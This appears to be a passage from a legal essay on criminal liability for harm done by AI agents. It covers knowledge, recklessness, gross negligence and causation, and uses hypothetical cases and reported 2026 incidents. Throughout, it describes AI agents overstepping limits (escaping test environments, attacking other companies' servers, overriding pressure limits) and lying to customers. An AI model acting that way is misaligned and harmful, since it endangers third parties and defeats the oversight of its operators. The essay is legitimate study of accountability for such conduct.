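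OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes his objection that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. His objection concerns fairness more than foresight. If anything, a challenge the whole industry has recognised is easier to foresee, although his reply gives no date for that recognition.

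The value of the figure of 80 as evidence depends on when staff learned of the incidents. An incident that staff noticed in June helps to show what they expected in July, but a June incident that they discovered only in October, while searching old records, does not. The California Attorney General acknowledges that OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. A criminal court would need to know who found out about each incident and when.

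Bonta alleges in the complaint that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its AI agents had escaped. The difference may not matter for the civil claim, but it could decide a criminal case, because OpenAI must have seen the signs to have ignored them. Whether either would be a crime depends on the law of recklessness and gross negligence.

### When a small risk becomes a near certainty

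Test results often take the form of a rate. Suppose a developer has found that its AI agent commits one serious overreach in every 1,000 runs, and then starts 10,000 more. If *p* is the chance of overreach in one run and *n* is the number of runs, and if the runs are independent of each other, the chance of at least one overreach is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

The chance of at least one overreach would be about 10% with 100 runs and about 63% with 1,000. With 10,000 runs, the developer should expect about ten overreaches and can be practically certain of at least one, which looks like knowledge in the code's sense. Yet for any single run, the developer can be 99.9% confident that the agent won't overreach.

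The legal scholar Kenneth Simons examines whether this counts as knowledge in *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012). A driver who enters a narrow alley, practically certain of hitting a pedestrian in it, has individualised knowledge. A company that starts a huge construction project, confident from experience that some workers will be seriously injured, has only statistical knowledge. Both are practically certain that someone will get hurt, but most people and most courts regard the driver as far more culpable. Simons gives a qualified defence of the distinction.

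If statistical foresight counted as knowledge, the size of an operation could turn an acceptable risk into a serious crime. A railway that runs a million trains knows that some passengers will die, while a railway that runs ten trains does not, even if its trains are less safe. Ten thousand small firms that each ran the AI agent once would create the same total danger as one firm that ran it 10,000 times, but none of the small firms would know that harm was coming. This approach would also bypass the question of whether the risk was worth taking, which is part of the definition of recklessness, because someone who knowingly kills can seldom use the benefits of the activity as a defense.

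The American Law Institute takes a similar position on civil claims. A comment in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of US law on civil wrongs, would treat a defendant as knowing that harm is substantially certain only when the harm is to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in one area. The night shift at the plant in DEATH might be such a class, but the owners of every computer on the internet are not.

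The case for calling it knowledge is stronger where the harm is not a side effect of something useful, or where the firm could easily prevent it. Suppose the firm in FRAUD learns that its AI agent lies in one sale in a thousand, but goes on selling to 10,000 customers and keeps the money from the false sales. The firm does not know which customers will hear a lie, but it could find out by reading the messages. The argument that the harm is an unavoidable part of doing business is much less persuasive here than it is for injuries on a building site.

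The decision to start the runs matters too. METR found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in its July experiments. It is natural to judge a large batch as a single act if one person starts it with one command, but more artificial to add up runs that different teams start a few at a time over a year.

### What the rate leaves out

The calculation assumes that runs are independent. Suppose instead that one test set-up in a hundred has a hidden flaw. One run in ten ends in serious overreach in a flawed set-up, and none does in a sound one. The average is still 1 in 1,000. But if the developer uses a single set-up for all 10,000 runs, the chance of any overreach is only about 1%, because the set-up is probably sound. If it is flawed, there will be about a thousand overreaches.

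Suppose the developer has already seen one overreach in that set-up. The set-up must then be a flawed one, and there is a 99.5% chance of at least one more overreach in another 50 runs. A specific warning can therefore be much better evidence of knowledge than an average, even one from a very large number of tests. OpenAI could reply that its repairs in early July created a new set-up, but a prosecutor would answer that the AI agents and the impossible tasks were the same.

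The real incidents were far from independent. METR studied 533 AI agents that were active on the message board during the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent's success made it easier for others to follow. At Anthropic, 6 out of 141,006 runs led to intrusions, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of at least one intrusion in 10,000 runs. But Anthropic reports that four of the six runs hit the same organisation, whose name happened to match the fictional target's. All six also depended on a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic calculated none of this in advance, so the figure could be evidence of its knowledge only for tests run after July.

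Rates also vary with how people use a model. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and tools its customers get. If a rate of 1 in 1,000 fell to 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one overreach in 10,000 independent runs would drop from near certainty to about 10%. A deployer that reads an alarming laboratory result may therefore have good reason to expect fewer problems in ordinary use, unless it removes those instructions.

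Some published figures are counts of incidents, not rates. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Nobody knows how many millions of runs were uneventful, so a developer can learn from such a list that a kind of overreach happens, but not how likely it is.

### Wilful blindness

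A developer might avoid finding out whether its agent exceeds instructions. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, US law treats some people who avoid the truth as if they knew it. The leading case is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil dispute in which a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. Drawing on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that to be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

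Wilful blindness covers less than its name suggests. A developer that never thinks about overreach is not wilfully blind, because it has no belief to avoid confirming. Nor is a developer that checks only a sample of its test records to save money. Anthropic generally reviewed its evaluations this way before July 2026. Sampling misses things, but developers don't usually do it to avoid learning the truth. The doctrine would fit a laboratory director who hears that an AI agent has probably entered other companies' systems and orders staff to delete the network logs unread so that nobody can confirm it.

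The decision at OpenAI on June 27 does not fit either. The responders investigated the alert and worked out where the activity came from before advising that the run could continue. If they made a mistake, it was in deciding what to do with what they knew.

Wilful blindness also concerns existing facts, so it cannot cover a crime that an AI agent has not yet committed. A developer can be wilfully blind to the fact that the agent has escaped before, for example, or that a test machine is connected to the internet. English courts likewise allow a jury to infer knowledge when someone deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious, as Lord Bridge explained in *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986).

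### Does using test results reward not looking?

If prosecutors can use a developer's own tests to prove what it knew, the developer might be safest testing less. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching its own records, and the two victims it was first able to reach had not noticed anything. Without that search, there might have been no evidence. METR acknowledges a related worry that its writing about OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. For its earlier report on four developers, METR let the companies withdraw without public notice before they approved the release of their information.

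The decision to go ahead after a bad test result is what can incriminate a developer, rather than the result itself. A developer that finds a problem, fixes it and tests again has better evidence of its own care than one with no test records. Clean results from thorough trials can also help to clear people, as they would the managers in DEATH.

Lawmakers can also protect some disclosures. US pilots who report their own unintentional rule violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme could encourage AI developers to report near misses, such as an agent leaving a test environment without harming anyone. The scheme would be harder to justify if it also stopped prosecutors from proving that a company had known about ten near misses before a disaster.

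These replies work less well against a developer that never tests. The developer could in principle be found negligent, since a reasonable developer would have tested, but English law has left a gap. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly and missed signs of a condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction for gross negligence manslaughter, holding that the jury had to judge whether a risk of death was obvious from what the optometrist knew at the time, leaving out what a proper examination would have revealed. On that approach, plant managers who put an AI agent in charge without any trials might be harder to convict of manslaughter than managers who ran trials and read the results.

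A legal duty to test removes some of the advantage of not knowing about a risk. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and to report serious incidents. In Great Britain, employers must already assess risks to their workers, and failing to do so is an offence. The operator in DEATH could not escape that duty by staying ignorant. But a conviction for failing to assess risks would not cover the worker's death.

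## Recklessness and gross negligence

Knowingly taking a risk of harm is often not a crime. A surgeon may perform a difficult operation knowing that it could kill the patient, and a city may open a swimming pool knowing that somebody could drown. If a developer or deployer ran an AI agent knowing that it might exceed its instructions, criminal liability depends partly on how good its reasons were for taking that risk.

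Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code divides recklessness into four requirements:

- The defendant was aware of the risk and went ahead anyway.
- The risk was substantial.
- The risk was unjustifiable.
- Going ahead was a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would have behaved in the same situation.

Someone who reduces a risk may still know that some of it remains. In *Chief Constable of Avon and Somerset v Shimmen* (1986), a martial arts enthusiast aimed a kick close to a shop window to impress his friends and broke it, though he said he had allowed a margin of a couple of inches. The English court held that he was reckless because he had seen the risk and knew he had only reduced it. A laboratory that repairs one hole in its test environment is in a similar position if its staff suspect there are others. If they honestly believe they have closed every hole, they are at most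 negligent.

A risk can be substantial even when the harm is unlikely. In *People v. Hall* (2000), Hall, a ski-lift worker in Colorado, skied too fast to stay in control, flew off a bump and killed another skier. The lower courts dismissed the charge of reckless manslaughter because the chance of killing anyone was below 50%. Colorado's Supreme Court sent the case to trial, holding that judges must consider how serious the harm would be as well as how likely it is. The jury convicted Hall of the lesser crime of criminally negligent homicide.

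The requirement of a gross deviation protects people who reasonably try to weigh a risk and get it a little wrong. Without it, a manager who spent slightly too little on safety could be as guilty as one who spent nothing.

In English law, a person is reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will happen and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know of, to take that risk. The House of Lords set this test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers behind a shop, thrown them under a plastic bin and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Under an earlier decision, *R v Caldwell* (1981), the boys were reckless because the danger would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and quashed their convictions.

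The English test requires neither a substantial risk nor a gross deviation, so in theory it covers more people than the American one. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because taking a small risk is often reasonable. But an English prosecutor could argue that even a tiny risk was unreasonable if the defendant had nothing to gain by taking it.

### Probability, severity, benefit and cost

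The same risk can be justifiable in one place but not in another. Suppose two chemical plants have AI agents that are equally likely to kill a worker by overriding a pressure limit. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the AI agent kills a worker | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| Best alternative | Add a mechanical cut-off that the agent cannot override | Go back to human operators |
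| Yearly chance of a death under the alternative | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years with the AI agent alone | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expected deaths over 20 years under the alternative | 0.0004 | 0.1 |

At Plant B, the AI agent is safer than the people it replaced, so using it is easy to justify. Plant A's managers could remove nearly all the danger by buying the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off costs $100,000 and society values preventing a death at $10 million. Over 20 years, it would prevent 0.0396 expected deaths, worth $396,000, or about four times its price.

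If the cut-off cost $390,000 instead, the benefit would barely exceed the cost. A manager who decided against buying it might have made the wrong choice, but it would hardly be a crime. If the cut-off cost $1,000, refusing to buy it would look like a gross deviation.

Courts do not require this calculation, and it ignores how the gains and risks are divided. The owners of Plant A would keep the $100,000 while the workers bore the danger, and a jury may give that more weight than the total. Even if the managers had no reliable estimate of the risk, they would know that a pressure vessel can kill people, that their AI agent ignores pressure limits and that a cut-off is cheap. That knowledge may be enough for a jury.

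### The value of testing dangerous models

The laboratory in BREAK-IN has a serious defence. Somebody has to find out how well AI agents can attack computer systems, preferably before criminals or customers do. Staff have a good reason to switch off the safeguards, since they would learn little about the abilities of an agent that refuses to attack anything. The EU's AI Act requires some testing of this kind. A court that ignored these benefits would misapply the law, because the Model Penal Code requires it to consider the purpose of the defendant's conduct.

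However, the value of a test does not justify every risk taken in running it. If the laboratory could have learned the same things on computers with no connection to the outside world, the connection added unnecessary risk. The defence is stronger if the test required a connection, for example because the AI agent had to download software to attempt realistic tasks. The laboratory would still have to explain why it neither used a more limited connection nor had someone watch the test and stop it at the first sign of escape.

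Records of precautions help with this explanation, though they may also prove that staff were aware of the danger. Mukherjee and Chang suggest using an AI system's safety architecture (the protections built into it) as a proxy for the standard of care. That would help a court assess the design of the agent in BREAK-IN, but not the staff's decision to continue after it escaped.

### A fatal dog attack and a nightclub fire

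Courts have long dealt with people who released a danger without directing it at anyone. In January 2001, two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Her neighbour Marjorie Knoller had taken one of them out without a muzzle. Knoller did not order an attack, but a vet had warned her and her husband in writing about the dogs, and witnesses described about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs.

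A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. Under California law, a person who does not intend to kill can be guilty of murder if they consciously disregard a danger to life. The trial judge thought this required awareness of a high probability of death and ordered a new trial on the murder charge. An appeal court thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the state's Supreme Court rejected both views and held that the defendant must know that their conduct endangers someone's life. The trial court later reinstated the murder conviction.

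None of the earlier incidents in *Knoller* had killed anyone, so the case suggests that a series of milder incidents can help to prove awareness of a worse danger. This would help a prosecutor in BREAK-IN, where the staff had seen the AI agent escape but had never seen it enter another company's servers. The comparison is imperfect, because everyone knows that a large dog can be dangerous, while people have had little experience of escaped AI agents.

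*Commonwealth v. Welansky* (1944) arose from a fire at the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub, that killed more than 490 people. Barnett Welansky, who ran the club, was in hospital that night. The fire probably started when an employee lit a match to see while replacing a light bulb. Many guests died because emergency exits were locked or hard to find.

Massachusetts' highest court upheld Welansky's conviction for involuntary manslaughter. The prosecution did not have to prove that he had caused the fire, because fire is always a danger in a crowded club and he had failed to protect his guests from it, however it started. Similarly, a prosecutor in DEATH would not need to explain why the AI agent overrode the limit that night. It would be enough to prove that managers knew overrides happened and had left the workers unprotected against them.

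The Massachusetts court also said that a defendant too heedless to notice a grave danger could still be reckless if an ordinary person would have noticed it. Under both the Model Penal Code and *R v G*, such a defendant would be negligent rather than reckless.

### Conditional intent

Most legal systems in continental Europe divide fault into intent and negligence, with no separate category for recklessness, so their courts have to decide which of the two covers someone who knowingly takes a risk. A person has conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*) if they see that harm might happen and accept that outcome (Giannini and Kwik 2023, *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*). A person who sees the same possibility but unreasonably dismisses it, or fails to take it seriously, is guilty only of conscious negligence. Some scholars would instead draw the line by how serious a risk the person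 knew about.

Countries also differ on how likely the harm must be. According to Giannini and Kwik, Dutch law requires a considerable chance, while in German law any chance is enough. A Dutch court might therefore acquit a developer of an intentional crime because the AI agent rarely exceeded its instructions, whereas a German court would still have to consider whether the developer accepted the outcome.

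In one Italian case, the distinction between accepting a risk and conscious negligence determined whether an executive was guilty of intentional or negligent homicide. In December 2007, a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The plant was due to close, and its managers had postponed spending on fire safety. In 2011, a court convicted Harald Espenhahn, the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary, of intentional homicide because it found that he had accepted the risk of deaths. An appeal court reduced this to negligent homicide, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014 that he had been consciously negligent. One test the court discussed was whether the defendant would have acted the same way if he had been certain that people would die.

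On that test, the managers in DEATH almost certainly lacked conditional intent. They wanted higher production, and a burst vessel would stop production as well as kill workers. The firm in FRAUD, by contrast, profits from every false statement the AI agent makes. If the firm would have kept selling even when certain that the agent would lie, a court could more easily conclude that it accepted the lies.

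### Gross negligence

Under English law, a person can commit manslaughter by gross negligence without having noticed the danger. In *R v Adomako* (1994), during an operation, an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that the tube supplying the patient with oxygen had come loose, and the patient died. The House of Lords upheld his conviction, holding that a jury must decide whether the defendant breached a duty of care, whether the breach caused the death and whether, given the risk of death, the conduct was so bad that it should count as criminal.

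The last part is somewhat circular, as Lord Mackay acknowledged in the leading judgment, because the jury convicts if it thinks the conduct was criminal. This makes verdicts hard to predict, especially in an industry with few settled standards. But a more exact rule might soon be out of date, and juries already judge what is reasonable in other cases.

*Adomako* left open exactly what risk the defendant should have foreseen. Later decisions require a serious and obvious risk of death, so even a risk of serious injury is not enough. Under *R v Rose* (2017), the risk must also have been obvious from what the defendant knew at the time.

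The managers in DEATH had read the trial results, so *Rose* would not help them much. It would be more useful to an engineer who had noticed odd pressure readings but not investigated them.

A developer might also argue that every other developer does the same. Courts usually treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US civil case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs had them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A criminal court, however, would have to find a gross failure, which is harder if careful people throughout the industry do the same.

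### The duty to act after creating a danger

Someone who creates a danger innocently may commit a crime by doing nothing about it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson. Dropping the cigarette was an accident, but once he knew about the fire he had a duty to take reasonable steps to deal with it, such as calling the fire brigade.

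Massachusetts' highest court applied a similar rule in *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002). Two homeless people had accidentally started a fire in an empty warehouse and left without reporting it, and six firefighters died. The court reinstated manslaughter charges that a judge had dismissed.

Staff who learn of an intrusion only after starting a test may therefore be culpable for failing to stop the AI agent, even if the launch was blameless. Reasonable steps might include shutting the agent down, cancelling any passwords it has obtained and warning the victim. In *R v Evans* (2009), a manslaughter case about an overdose, the English Court of Appeal extended the duty to people who ought to know that a danger they helped to create has become life-threatening.

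A breach of the duty matters only if the offence can be committed by failing to act. Homicide and arson can be, because they are defined by a result. It is less clear that an engineer who watches an AI agent copy files from another company's server has personally "accessed" that server by doing nothing.

### When negligence fails

Giannini and Kwik use the term "negligence failures" for cases where AI causes harm but the usual ingredients of negligence (awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking) do not identify anyone who is liable. They apply Abbott and Sarch's idea of an irreducible AI crime to negligence, mainly using self-driving cars as examples.

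A driver who sets off with defective brakes can easily imagine the consequences, but the owner of a self-driving car cannot be expected to predict that sunlight reflected from a rooftop will make it malfunction for a moment. If the software is too complex for even its makers to understand, a defendant may be able to show that no reasonable person could have foreseen a crash.

Giannini and Kwik also discuss what they call generic risk. Everyone knows that machines sometimes fail, so if that knowledge were enough for guilt, people would be strictly liable for every mechanical fault. They contrast defective brakes, whose effects are limited and easy to imagine, with a failing AI system, which could in theory do anything. This is a good reason not to convict someone who merely knew that AI agents are unreliable, but it does not apply to the managers in DEATH, who had seen their agent override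 the limits that protected the workers.

Responsibility may also be spread among many people. A self-driving car might crash because of mischievous data labellers, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board rushing for profit. Each person's contribution may have been too small for them to foresee a death. Giannini and Kwik also warn against treating human supervision of the machine as a simple solution. People who passively monitor automated systems become less attentive, and they may have only seconds to take over when something goes wrong.

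The death of Elaine Herzberg illustrates several of these problems. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its software was not designed to expect people to cross outside marked crossings. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to intervene but had been looking down, and police found that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show.

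The car's failure to recognise a pedestrian was a malfunction rather than overreach, because it did not help the car complete its journey. In 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Vasquez pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

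The investigators considered Vasquez's inattention the probable cause of the crash but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The outcome fits the worry that criminal law will focus on the person nearest to the machine, whose mistake is easy to describe to a jury, while the decisions that left that person alone with a boring task go unpunished. It does not prove that Uber's managers were innocent, since prosecutors decline cases for many reasons, including lack of evidence.

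Some countries have tried to avoid this result. Giannini and Kwik describe British proposals to give the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving vehicle immunity for how the vehicle drives, and to create offences for producers who mislead people about how their systems work. Parliament adopted a version of these proposals in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The offences suit cases where a company knew about a danger and hid it, because a prosecutor only has to prove what the company told the regulator or left out.

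### The three cases

DEATH is the strongest case for both standards. The managers knew that the AI agent had overridden the limits and what the limits were for. They would probably reply that they had ordered the agent never to exceed them, but that order was a weak precaution because trials had shown that the agent disobeyed it. Unless the plant had another effective safeguard, such as a relief valve that the agent could not control, a jury could find that putting the agent into service was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding manager would do.

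Under the Model Penal Code, a manager who causes a death commits manslaughter if reckless and negligent homicide if negligent. In England, the likely charge is gross negligence manslaughter, because the employer's managers may owe the workers a duty of care and the trial results made the risk of death foreseeable. The best defence would be evidence that the managers had changed the agent after the trials and found no overrides when they tested it again, because their mistake would then have been to trust the second set of results.

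In FRAUD, the firm's managers were reckless about the AI agent's false statements if they had read the developer's tests and still let the agent sell insurance without checking its messages. Reading even a small sample of the messages would have taken little effort. If the managers never looked at the tests, they may have been negligent. The developer has a better defence than the managers, as long as its warning was clear.

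Neither company has caused a death, an injury or damage to property. Recklessly or negligently causing somebody to lose money is generally not a crime, and the main fraud offences require dishonesty or intent. The managers' behaviour may therefore have been reckless without being criminal.

BREAK-IN has the same problem. The staff knew that the AI agent could leave the test environment, and a jury might well find that continuing without a better barrier was unjustifiable. But the result was unauthorised access and copied data, and the US computer offence requires more than recklessness, even in the clause that mentions it.

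If the AI agent had instead broken into a hospital and shut down a ventilator, manslaughter would be a possible charge, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the staff foresaw, or should have foreseen, a risk of death. Proving they knew the agent might steal data from a software company would not be enough. The case would be much stronger if the agent had disabled whatever equipment it reached in earlier runs.

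### Warnings seen and a mistake unnoticed

The incidents of 2026 show how the two standards differ. Some of OpenAI's staff saw signs that AI agents were getting out before the July attack, and the company resumed testing after repairs. Anthropic's staff believed that their test environment had no internet access, and nobody noticed that it did.

Whether the people at OpenAI who resumed the tests were reckless depends mainly on what they thought the repairs had achieved. If they believed the repairs had made the environment secure, they were not aware of the risk, even if they should have been. If they thought the agents would probably find another way out but wanted the results anyway, they resemble the martial artist in *Shimmen*. A court would still count the repairs in their favour when considering whether the remaining risk was justifiable.

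Anthropic's staff could hardly be reckless about a connection they did not know existed. They may have been negligent in failing to check for it, but the failure is harder to call gross because they had relied on a specialist firm to provide a closed environment. *Rose* supports the same conclusion.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from these intrusions, so it would be wrong to conclude that either company committed a crime of recklessness or gross negligence. The contrast matters more for a future incident in which an AI agent causes physical harm. After the 2026 disclosures, a developer that did not check its connections would find it harder to argue that the oversight was an ordinary mistake.

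### Endangerment and Italy's new offence

Some offences punish people for creating a danger, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, a person commits reckless endangerment by recklessly doing something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury. In DEATH, the managers could have committed this offence as soon as they put the AI agent in charge, even if the vessel had never burst. Liability then depends less on luck, because managers who take the same risk are guilty of the same offence whether or not a worker is nearby.

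The argument against extending such offences to every danger from AI is that criminal law would become a general tool for managing risk. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, distinguishes malicious interactions with AI, which people design to cause harm, from dangerous ones, which are lawful but can still go wrong. She warns that fear of dangerous interactions may lead to harsher and broader punishment, but accepts that there may be gaps in responsibility to fill. An offence limited to serious dangers and culpable people would largely meet this concern.

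Italy has now created an offence of this type, though not through Law 132 of September 2025 itself. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, that law increased penalties for crimes committed with the support of AI and made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. It also delegated further rules to the government, which sent a draft decree to parliament on June 24, 2026 (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026).

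The government adopted the final version as Legislative Decree 160 of September 9, 2026. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the new rules apply from September 30. They add Article 437-bis to the criminal code. This article punishes people who fail to adopt technical safety measures or human oversight for a high-risk AI system, if the failure endangers someone's life or safety, public safety or the security of the state.

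Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, analyses the offence mainly from the draft. The offence covers the design, training, production, sale and professional use of high-risk systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them. Omitting a safeguard is punishable only if it causes a concrete danger. An intentional omission carries one to five years in prison if it endangers an individual's life or safety, and two to eight years if it endangers public safety or state security. The draft also punished gross negligence, with a lower penalty, a threshold taken from Italian law on medical errors. Before approving the final text, the government added a separate provision for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight.

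Companies can be liable too. The draft set fines of 600 to 1,000 units, or roughly €155,000 to €1.5 million under Italy's general rules on company fines. Rinaldini notes that Italian law allows a company to be liable even if nobody can identify the individual offender, which may be useful when many people have worked on a system. She also worries that courts will interpret gross negligence too broadly. Technical standards for AI change quickly, and even a diligent operator may struggle to predict what a complex system will do, so punishing every technical error would amount to liability without fault.

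The managers in DEATH could face prosecution under the new article if their AI agent qualifies as high-risk. It might qualify, because the AI Act's list of regulated products includes pressure equipment, but a court would have to decide whether the agent was a safety component of that equipment or merely controlled production. The article would be of little use in FRAUD, where the danger was to customers' money, or in BREAK-IN, where the agent was a test system for attacking computers and the copied data put nobody's life or safety at risk.

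## Causation through an AI agent, and the innocent agent

A reckless manager is guilty of manslaughter only if their conduct caused a death. In DEATH, the managers' lawyers would probably argue that the explosion was caused by the AI agent's decision to override the pressure limit, not by the managers' decision to use the agent.

Courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct (factual causation). If it would not have, they ask whether the link between the conduct and the harm is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible (legal causation).

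In *R v White* (1910), a man put cyanide in his mother's drink, but she died of heart failure before the poison took effect. He was guilty of attempted murder, not murder, because she would have died anyway. The managers in DEATH are in a worse position if human operators would have kept the pressure within its limits that night.

The but-for test is harder to apply when several people each launch a batch of AI agents. If ten employees had each started 70 of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the attack might well have succeeded even if any one of them had launched none. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reversed a heroin dealer's conviction for causing a customer's death, because the customer had taken several drugs and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. An employee could use the same argument, but it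 would not help the company, because a court can ask what would have happened if the company had launched no agents.

Every event has countless but-for causes, including the birth of the engineer who started the test, so courts need a further limit. In *R v Hughes* (2013), a man without insurance or a full licence was driving faultlessly when a driver who had taken heroin swerved into his camper van and died. The UK Supreme Court held that Hughes had not caused the death in the sense the offence required, because no fault in his driving had contributed to it. Similarly, if the operator in DEATH had forgotten to register its AI agent with a regulator, that breach would not make the operator responsible for the explosion. The prosecutor would have to link the death to a fault in how the operator used the agent, such as running it without a cut-off.

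English judges tell juries that the defendant's conduct must be more than a minimal cause. It need not be the only cause, or even the main one. The managers would therefore gain little by proving that a poor weld also helped the vessel to burst.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

The most important limit on legal causation concerns other people's choices. *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) describes *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), in which the defendant prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself, handed back the empty syringe and died. According to the CCRC, which refers possible miscarriages of justice to the appeal courts, the Court of Appeal upheld Kennedy's manslaughter conviction in 2005. The House of Lords then quashed it.

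The Lords reasoned that informed adults of sound mind make their own decisions, so nobody else causes what they freely choose to do. They quoted the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, if the second person intends to exploit the situation and the two are not acting together. They also quoted the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, who said that urging people to do something does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. The Lords concluded that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult chooses to take the drug.

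This rule can protect even someone who wanted the victim to die. In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a man who pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and stood to inherit from him. The jury found that Field had intended to kill Farquhar, who died after drinking strong whisky and taking a sedative. The trial judge had told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink need not break the chain of causation if he did not know that Field meant the whisky to kill him.

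The Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, quashed the murder conviction and ordered a retrial. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed in December 2026. A supplier's secret wish for the drinker to die does not make the decision to drink uninformed. But the Court of Appeal added that if Field had slipped the sedative to Farquhar without his knowledge, intending him to drink it and die, that would have been a straightforward murder.

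Cherkassky, in *Kennedy and Unlawful Act Manslaughter*, doubts the reasoning behind the rule and compares it with "fright and flight" cases, in which victims hurt themselves while trying to escape. In *R v Roberts* (1971), for example, a woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver, who was assaulting her. The court asked whether her reaction was reasonably foreseeable, and held that he had caused her injuries. One answer is that a frightened person does not choose freely, while the man who took Kennedy's heroin did.

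### Whether an AI agent's decision breaks the chain

An AI agent's decision can look deliberate and informed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recorded that the attack was outside their task and went ahead. They might meet the test in *Kennedy* if it were a test of intelligence.

But the rule depends on responsibility. The Lords made exceptions for the young, people not fully responsible for their actions and people who have been deceived. A gifted nine-year-old can plan a burglary and know exactly what it involves, but an adult who sends the child to commit it cannot plead that the child chose freely. The case for treating an AI agent as a free and responsible adult is even weaker, because the law does not hold AI agents responsible for anything.

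The opposite view would also have the absurd result that a user could go free after an AI agent did the harm they ordered. Suppose a user tells an agent to poison a reservoir, and it does. If the agent's decision counted as free, deliberate and informed, the user would not have caused the poisoning. A user who gave the same order to a human would be guilty through complicity, but complicity requires a principal offender who commits a crime, and an AI agent can't commit one. The Lords made a similar point in *Kennedy* when they said that Kennedy could not be an accomplice of the man who injected himself, because the man committed no crime by doing so.

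A human adult's free decision breaks the chain of causation whether the adult follows a suggestion or ignores it. A defence lawyer might avoid the absurdity by suggesting that an AI agent's decision should break the chain only when the agent disobeys, but that would be a different rule from the one for humans.

The better argument for the defence is that an agent's act can break the chain of causation even if the agent is not free, because natural events can break it if they are abnormal enough. Someone who knocks a victim unconscious and leaves them below the high-water mark causes their death if the tide comes in and drowns them. If lightning kills the victim first, a court would probably treat the death as a coincidence. When an AI agent reaches its goal by a strategy that nobody had imagined, the defence can argue that the strategy was abnormal in the same way as the lightning. Sachoulidou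 accepts that an AI system's unpredictability may make the causal link hard to establish, or even mean that there is none.

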